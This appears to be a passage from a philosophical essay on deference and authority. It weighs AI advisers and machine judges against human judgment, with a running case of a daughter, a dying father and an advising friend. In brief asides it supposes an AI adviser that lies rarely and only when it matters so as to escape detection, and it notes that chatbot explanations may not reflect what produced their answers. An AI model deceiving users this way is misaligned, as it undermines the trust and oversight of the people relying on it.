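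Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers existing systems, such as programs that read medical scans, and argues that the usual objections to pre-emption apply to them with more force. A program's good record may lead people to assume that it has already considered their own reasons. It shows no hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. If a doctor replaces his reasons with an unexplained output, he is also left with no medical reasons at all. (Chatbots now readily offer reasons, but these need not be what produced the answer.)

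Lange recommends a total-evidence rule for cases where an AI system has a well-established advantage. Under this rule, the user defers to the system by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered.

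This rule is closer to pre-emption with four exceptions than to weighing, because the user's own opinion makes no difference unless an exception applies. That may be an advantage, since a doctor can check four conditions more easily than estimate how far his errors overlap with a program's. But the rule is of limited use in moral matters. Without an independent check on moral verdicts, nobody could validate a moral adviser as researchers validate a scan-reading program, so the first exception would nearly always apply. Users following the rule would also miss an adviser that lied rarely and only when it mattered, because its errors would not recur often enough for anyone to notice a pattern. Lange himself thinks few current systems would easily qualify for deference.

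### From single decisions to habits

Deferring to a better judge can be a bad habit even if it is right each time. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the law professor Thomas Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment. He accepts that deferring to it is often rational, but warns that doing so repeatedly over a career may erode the abilities people would need to keep meaningful control of the machine. Kant blamed people's dependence on others partly on a lack of courage. Smith thinks courage is not the issue here because every step towards dependence was sound, so urging people to think for themselves will not cure it.

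Suppose that after ten years of asking her friend about everything, the daughter is right only 60 per cent of the time when she judges alone. Her decline strengthens the case for deferring, because the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 30. It also leaves her less able to protect herself from deception. Following a possible deceiver would now be better than judging alone until the chance of deception reached 37.5 per cent, instead of 25. A disagreement would also be weaker evidence of deception, raising a 25 per cent suspicion to about 32 per cent instead of 39.

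She could stay in practice by deciding some questions alone, but while her judgment was still at 70 per cent, she would make about four extra mistakes in every twenty. It would be better to make up her mind before asking the friend, and then follow the friend if they disagreed. She would be right as often as someone who followed the friend without thinking about the question, and the friend's answer could not have influenced her own. This would take time, and she might find it uncomfortable to learn how often she was wrong.

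Institutions often encourage the opposite. If a parole officer must write a report only when she departs from a program's recommendation, she will soon have little practice in disagreeing. Smith concludes that preserving judgment is a problem of institutional design. He also distinguishes people who decide for themselves from officials who decide for others. A man managing his own affairs may decide how much taking part in the decision matters to him. A judge in court does not have that choice, because the litigant has a claim to a decision from someone answerable for it. She must therefore adopt the machine's analysis as her own and not merely sign it. The daughter falls somewhere between the two, since she holds no office but is deciding for her father.

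In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai want artificial moral advisers to help users judge for themselves, mainly by asking questions, as Socrates did. In their example, Rahij can either tell Sonja that it is raining or point at the window and let her see for herself. An adviser that issues instructions, like Rahij telling Sonja about the rain, may improve what its users do, but they will be no better at judging if they lose access to it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai make the same complaint about the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, whose users may feel that their moral work is over once they have entered their principles.

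Pointing also seems to make the adviser's aims less of a problem. Rahij often jokes that Sonja has got her statistics wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. Similarly, the friend might ask what the father would do with the news. If the question reminds the daughter that he has kept every letter his son ever sent, she has learned something that does not depend on the friend's honesty.

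The method has drawbacks, some of which Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge. Thinking is tiring, people may not bother to answer questions from an adviser they do not respect, and they can learn only what they can see for themselves. A better judge is most useful on questions where the daughter cannot see the answer even with help, where a hint may leave her as likely to go wrong as before. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai mainly want to improve people's moral motives, so they can accept some wrong answers more easily than the daughter can.

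An adviser who only asks questions can also mislead. If the friend wanted silence for her own reasons, she could ask about the father's pain, his sleep and his fear of dying alone, and never ask whether he would want to write to his son. Each question would be fair, and the daughter would reach the friend's conclusion believing it was her own. Smith sees a similar danger in court, where a system that prepares the record can determine which questions come before the judge. A review of outcomes alone would not reveal this influence.

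## From knowing better to having the right to decide

Suppose the daughter knows that her friend is honest and nearly always right, and tells her father the truth anyway. The friend could fairly call this foolish. It is less clear that the friend could also complain of disobedience, as a sergeant could if a private ignored an order. Premise (4) implies that she could, because a right to decide gives other people a duty to comply.

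### Rule by the wise

Plato gave the best-known argument of this kind, about cities rather than friends. In the *Republic*, Socrates compares a city to a ship on which the sailors fight over who should steer. None of them has learned navigation, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a useless stargazer. Socrates thinks that cities will go on suffering until philosophers rule them. His argument has three steps:

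- Political questions have correct answers.
- Some people know those answers better than others.
- Therefore those people should rule.

(A navigator knows how to reach a port but not which port the passengers should want to visit, so the comparison helps Plato only if philosophers know that too. He thinks they do.)

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts the first two steps and calls the last one the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The argument needs a further principle, perhaps that whoever knows best what should be done may make laws and enforce them. Estlund finds this implausible. If it were true, we could find out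 whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether they were correct, and if they were powerful enough, only they would have to decide this. He thinks the principle is no better when applied to economists.

Estlund requires a justification of political authority to be acceptable from every qualified point of view. Mistaken views often qualify, but crazy and vicious ones, such as the view that one race may rule the others, do not. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt that he does, so Catholic doctrine cannot justify coercing them. People can also reasonably doubt that the best-educated citizens are the best judges, since those citizens may share some bias that nobody has noticed. Estlund suspects that no ranking of citizens by political wisdom would meet his requirement.

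Estlund still thinks it matters whether decisions are good. Tossing a coin would be a fair way to choose between two laws, but hardly anyone would accept it. A jury's verdict obliges the jailer to hold a convicted man even if the jury was wrong, partly because trials tend to find the truth. For Estlund, democracy has similar authority. It makes better decisions than chance would, and better ones than any other procedure acceptable from every qualified point of view. Most citizens never consented to democracy, but he argues that when refusing consent would have been wrong, an arrangement has the same authority as if they had consented.

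This doesn't seem to help the friend. If it would be wrong for the daughter to refuse to put herself under the friend's authority, the friend might have that authority without asking. But the daughter could refuse and still promise to listen carefully, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with that.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Estlund's requirement rules out every form of rule by the wise. For example, people who could never agree on who the wisest citizens are might all agree that someone who cannot name the governing party is not one of them. Lippert-Rasmussen has a different reason for denying that greater expertise always justifies greater authority, which is that the available options may depend on who chooses. Suppose a council of experts picks the best flood defences that a town can afford to build with paid labour. A town meeting would have picked only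 the second-best plan on its list, but hundreds of people would have volunteered to dig for a plan they had voted on, so all the plans on that list would have been better. The town would then have done better with the less expert decision. (A wise enough council might foresee this and call the meeting itself.)

Jason Brennan, a political philosopher who defends giving more power to people who know more, thinks he can do so without claiming that knowing more makes anyone boss. He argues from incompetence instead. If a jury ignored the evidence, the defendant could object to being punished on its verdict, and Brennan thinks citizens can object in the same way to the decisions of an ignorant electorate. This principle only disqualifies people from ruling, so it avoids the fallacy. But somebody still has to decide who is incompetent, and qualified people may disagree about that as much as they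 do about who is wise. The principle also wouldn't be enough to establish premise (4). If the daughter were too distraught to decide, it wouldn't follow that the friend should decide, rather than an aunt or the father's doctor.

### Authority as a service

Raz's account of authority contains the kind of principle that Estlund finds missing, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes it. Under this thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the other's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

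Raz calls this the service conception because an authority has to serve the people it binds. Its directives should rest on reasons those people already have. If the friend told the daughter to keep quiet because a grieving man would be tiresome to visit, she would exceed any authority she had. As Raz admits, the theory relies on very few ideas, and many readers have found it implausible.

Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, repeats Raz's example of a pharmacologist who may know more about a drug's safety than the officials who banned it. The ban may therefore have authority over her neighbours but not over her, though she should follow the law on other subjects like anyone else.

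A directive also pre-empts some of a person's own reasons for action, much as an authority's belief pre-empts reasons for belief in Zagzebski's theory. If the friend has authority and has already considered the father's claim to the truth, the daughter may keep thinking about that claim, but she should not act on it.

Raz thinks that people who obey in this way keep their own judgment. Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception* that, for Raz, they use it to recognise the authority, much as they use it when they decide to take advice. Raz gives consent a very small role. It may make the difference when a government almost deserves obedience, but it generally cannot create authority that nothing else supports. So on Raz's view the friend could have authority over the daughter even if the daughter had never agreed to it.

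Kirby thinks Raz has to choose whether people must reliably believe that someone has authority over them for that authority to exist. If they must, they rely on their own judgment, but a government that knows what is good may lack authority over citizens who are wrong about it. If they need not, the government can have authority over those citizens, but they are no longer relying on their own judgment.

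Quigley doubts that directives should exclude people's own reasons at all. During a pandemic, a government reasonably bans travel between districts. A resident learns that someone they love is suffering without proper care a few streets away, across the district boundary. The resident knows less about pandemics than the government does, so the ban seems to have authority over them, yet it also seems clear that they should go. Raz might say that the ban has no authority in this case, but the resident could find that out only by weighing the reasons that the ban was supposed to exclude.

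Quigley suggests that people should instead develop a habit of obeying good laws, and stop to think when something looks badly wrong. The daughter could form a similar habit of following her friend's advice. But the friend would have no right to complain if the habit lapsed.

### Deciding for oneself

Raz makes an exception when deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who does not care about slides loses nothing by leaving the question to the board. But if deciding this for herself were important to her autonomy, the board might have no authority over her on the question.

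That is hard to imagine for slides but easy for marriage. A matchmaker might choose happier marriages than people choose for themselves and still have no right to tell anyone whom to marry. So the exception may seem to cover every question about a person's own good.

Raz's reason for the exception suggests it covers only some of them. According to Kirby, Raz thinks autonomous people partly create what is valuable for them by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. A woman who decides to spend ten years restoring a boat makes it matter to her in a way it otherwise would not. But people don't create their need for water by choosing it. Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller who craves milk, has little interest in working out for himself what his body needs, so the exception would hardly protect his choice.

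Many decisions involve both kinds of question. A financial expert may know which pension fund will grow fastest, but how much a saver should give up at thirty to be comfortable at seventy depends partly on the life she wants to lead. The man who refused to have his gangrenous leg amputated may have known less than his surgeon about his chances of survival. But if he was in his right mind, few questions seem more his to decide than whether to live without the leg.

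Placani doubts that people can always tell whether the exception applies. Suppose a careers adviser would find a graduate a suitable job nine times out of ten, and the graduate would find one herself seven times out of ten. She may have no way of weighing the better odds against the value of making her own choice. If so, she cannot know whether the adviser has authority over her. Raz, however, thinks people must be able to know this about any real authority.

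The exception protects the daughter less, because she is mainly deciding what is good for her father. It may still protect her somewhat, since she helped create their relationship, and how honest they are with each other is part of it.

### What an expert may demand

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone can satisfy Raz's thesis without having any authority. In his example, which McBride quotes, Darwall has good reasons to save for his retirement, and he would do it better if he treated a financial expert's instructions as binding rather than as advice. The expert still has no right to his obedience. If he spends the money on a holiday, he is imprudent, but he does not owe her an apology. Raz thinks that authority involves a duty to obey, so his thesis seems to give the wrong result by his own standards.

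Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that the thesis provides "reasons of the wrong kind". If an eccentric offered you £1,000 to admire his dreadful painting, you would have a reason to try to admire it, but the painting would be no more admirable. Likewise, if the daughter would do better by treating her friend as an authority, she has a reason to do so, but that does not make the friend an authority. On Darwall's view, people have authority only if others are accountable to them. Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, explains that this can be true of a government, for instance if citizens who are accountable to one another have elected it.

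Raz agreed that the financial expert has no practical authority. He replied that once Darwall believes her, Darwall knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so her instruction no longer satisfies the thesis. If Raz is right, following premise (3) can undermine premise (4). Once the daughter believes the friend's verdict, the friend no longer knows better than she does whether to tell her father, so the friend has no authority over that decision. Raz thought expertise could support practical authority only when combined with something else, such as a need for coordination.

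This reply does not seem to cover every version of Darwall's example. People can believe an expert and still fail to act on the advice. Suppose he knew which fund to choose but always spent the money unless he treated the expert's instructions as orders. He would do better by obeying her, but she would still have no right to his obedience.

Some defenders of Raz deny that he infers that a directive is binding from the usefulness of treating it as binding. They can read his thesis as a direct account of when directives bind. Someone might similarly hold that promises bind because promising is a valuable practice, without inferring this from the usefulness of pretending that they bind. This reading may clear Raz of a bad inference, but it does not explain why someone who ignores a financial expert would wrong her.

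In another defence, Peter argues that people can hold themselves accountable for their beliefs as well as their actions. Someone who ignores the evidence in front of her may accept that she deserves blame, and if the evidence is about what she ought to do, she can also accept blame for acting against it. This seems right, but it makes her answerable to the truth rather than to the expert. The friend could release the daughter from a promise, but not from this duty.

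In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, Himma (2007) argues that people can often get the benefits of an expert's directive by giving it great weight, without letting it replace their own judgment. Patients with cancer often check their doctor's recommendations against recent research. Perhaps they should usually follow the doctor when the research disagrees, but they need not commit to this in advance. Himma allows exceptions, for instance if the expert is infallible and sincere, or if the patient is too poor a judge to second-guess the expert safely. A defender of Raz could reply that this last situation is very common.

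Himma also points out that someone can be justified in accepting another person's authority without that person having a right to rule, which is a more serious problem for premise (4). A man may sensibly resolve to do whatever his sister tells him about money, but if he changed his mind, he would not violate any right of hers, even if she were infallible.

### Acting together

Peter thinks that an expert's directive creates a duty when it triggers a reason that people already have, an idea she takes from Enoch. If you tell me that today is my grandmother's birthday, you only point out a reason I already had to call her. But a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing changes the situation. Drivers already had a reason to stop if someone started to cross, and now they have to stop. Similarly, drivers have a reason to use the same side of the road as everyone else, so when a government chooses the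 left, drivers have a duty to keep left.

Expertise adds little in that case, since a coin toss could settle the side. It matters more in another of Peter's examples, where a flight attendant directs the evacuation of a plane. The passengers must avoid blocking one another, and they need someone who knows what to do. Peter thinks an attendant who shouted random instructions in a panic would lack legitimate authority even if the instructions happened to be right.

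When the daughter is deciding alone, the friend's "do not tell him" triggers nothing of this kind. But suppose an aunt and a nurse also visit the father, and he asks each of them when his son is coming. If they all answer as they think best, he will hear conflicting stories, which may be worse for him than either truth or silence. So the three agree to follow the friend's lead. The daughter would then have some duty to keep quiet even if she disagreed, because the others would be relying on her. That duty would come from their agreement and the need to act together, and the friend's wisdom would explain only why they chose the friend to lead them.

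In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) draws a similar distinction in politics. Someone's expertise might be why others have to obey her, or it might only be a reason to give her an office that has authority on other grounds. If an office goes to the wrong person by mistake, that person has its authority, not the wiser candidate. Likewise, if the women had chosen the aunt, they would have had to follow her lead, even if the friend was the better judge.

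### Choosing whom to obey

Viehoff sees only one promising way to base a duty of obedience on expertise itself. People have reason to take whatever permissible steps will help them do what morality requires, and obeying a better judge may make up for their own poor judgment. For example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor who cannot treat him herself tells another passenger what to do. The second passenger has a duty to try to save the first, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do so.

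But obedience makes up for poor judgment only if choosing whom to obey takes less judgment than answering the moral questions oneself. Suppose a woman answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and she can follow either of two advisers. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. If the chance that she picks the better adviser is *p*, following her choice will make her right with probability 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.5*p*. This is more than 0.7 only if *p* is above 0.6. If she picked at random, she would be right 65 per cent of the time, so she would do better to judge for herself.

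Viehoff says that people must be better at identifying an expert than at judging the questions for themselves, and usually quite a bit better. That seems slightly too strong, because the woman in this example needs to pick the better adviser only a little over 60 per cent of the time. The threshold is this low because the worse adviser is sometimes right. If he were always wrong, she would have to pick correctly about 78 per cent of the time.

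Governments face a further difficulty because they claim authority over nearly everyone in their territory, so nearly everyone would have to identify the same expert. That person would have to be an expert on morality, because laws tell people what to do all things considered, whereas the doctor on the plane only has to know how to restart a heart. Viehoff thinks that people who disagree about morality will pick different moral experts, because they can check an expert's verdicts only against their own moral judgment. This is the credentials problem on a larger scale. They might agree about who is unbiased, but too many people are fairly unbiased for that to single out one expert.

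People could all obey the same expert without knowing that she was one, as small children obey their parents just because they are their parents. A society would benefit from obeying whoever held a certain rank if only wise people ever held it. But rank brings money and admiration, so unwise people would try to get it too. Citizens who did not know that the rank was supposed to indicate wisdom would not notice when it no longer did. The state can step in when parents are bad enough, but usually nobody can step in to stop bad rulers.

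Voters still have reason to prefer wise candidates. People who will obey whoever holds an office are better off when that person is a good judge, even if most of them cannot tell that she is. Viehoff adds that people who write constitutions should be more cautious than voters. Voters choose someone for a few years, but a constitution designed to select officeholders with certain virtues may still be in force a century later, when the country needs different ones.

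### Whose choice it is

Viehoff's case against political experts does not rule out the friend's authority. Only the daughter has to recognise that the friend is wise, and she has done so in a way Viehoff accepts, because she has often come to agree with the friend after more thought. So on his account the friend may well have authority over the daughter when the daughter has to act quickly. But Darwall's objection still applies, because even if the daughter has a duty to follow the friend's advice, it is not obvious that she owes that duty to the friend.

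Suppose the daughter were making a decision that affected only herself, such as whether to move abroad after the funeral. The friend could judge such things correctly nine times out of ten and still have no right to decide. The daughter would live with the consequences of any mistake, and Raz's exception covers this sort of choice.

She cannot give her own independence so much weight when somebody else will suffer if she is wrong. If she ignored a much better judge because she liked making her own decisions, her father could reasonably resent it. She may therefore have a duty to follow the friend's advice, but she would owe that duty to her father. He could release her from it by saying he would rather trust her than any of her friends. He could also have given the friend a right to decide, for example by asking her years ago to judge what he should hear if he became seriously ill. The friend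 would then have real authority, but it would come from his request, and the friend's insight would only have been his reason for making it.

Collective decisions are different again, because several people have to live with one answer and each may have an equal claim to a say. Suppose the owners of a block of flats can afford to mend the roof or install a lift, but not both. One owner, a surveyor, knows how long the roof will last, but she is no better than the others at judging whether keeping the top floor dry matters more than letting a disabled neighbour go out. If they vote for the lift, she has to pay her share, even if the roof was the better choice.

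Peter thinks political questions are often like this. Abortion, climate change and social services involve facts and values that are hard to establish, so people can reasonably contest what experts say about them. Governments can still have legitimate authority over these questions, because people can be accountable to one another for following a procedure. Two people in a dispute may appoint an arbitrator and abide by her decision without believing that it shows who was right. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, similarly argues that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority, although Raz's theory would require it to.

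For Peter, expertise still matters wherever it is reliable enough. A government loses legitimacy if it disregards such expertise, or if it claims expertise that nobody has. So if the surveyor had shown that the roof was about to fall in, a vote to leave it alone would have been much less binding on the people living under it.

### Decisions that a person must own

Some decisions may require a human being even if a machine would make them correctly. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a machine's decision about someone's life or liberty can be an injustice even when human experts agree with it. Her examples include sentencing a man to life in prison and refusing to pay for treatment that would save a life.

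Susienka relies on Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which everyone can claim just because they are a moral agent. To show this respect, whoever makes a decision has to face what it will mean for the particular person it affects and make it as their own. She thinks AI systems cannot do this, because they lack self-consciousness and do not share human vulnerability. Even if a machine could do it, it would not have the obligations that a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient. Her argument applies even if the machine makes no mistakes, so it does not rest on the need for someone to blame.

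Susienka also thinks that handing over such decisions is bad for the people who would otherwise make them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to wonder whether the law is just. If machines apply the law, people have fewer occasions to question it.

Susienka doubts that having a human judge approve each of the machine's decisions would be enough. Judges would be under pressure to agree with the machine, and might end up doing little except taking the blame for it. Still, her argument seems to allow what Smith asks of judges, which is to adopt a machine's analysis as their own rather than merely sign it.

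Part of Susienka's argument is weak. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others like them, and says that "probability tells us nothing about any individual case". But if a drug helps nine in ten patients with the same symptoms, a doctor has a good reason to prescribe it to a patient who has them. Human judges also draw on their experience of similar defendants.

Her claim about respect is more plausible, but acting on it could harm people. Suppose human judges would convict five in every hundred innocent defendants, and a machine would convict only one. Insisting on human judges would then send four more of them to prison, and those four would presumably have preferred the machine. Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably choose machines for some decisions, and that people who have suffered from biased judges might want a machine instead. She thinks the public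 should debate when people have a right to a human decision.

Cox (2026) questions whether machine judges would make better decisions in the first place, though they may look like Hercules, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imagined ideal judge. The builders of such a machine usually have to fix its objectives in advance, and they may be uncertain which are right.

Susienka's argument is about machines, but part of it applies to the friend. The friend is a moral agent and can take the decision as seriously as anyone, but she is not the man's daughter. If the daughter kept quiet only because the friend had told her to, she would not have faced what her silence meant for him. She could still follow the friend's advice, but she would have to face this and make the decision herself.
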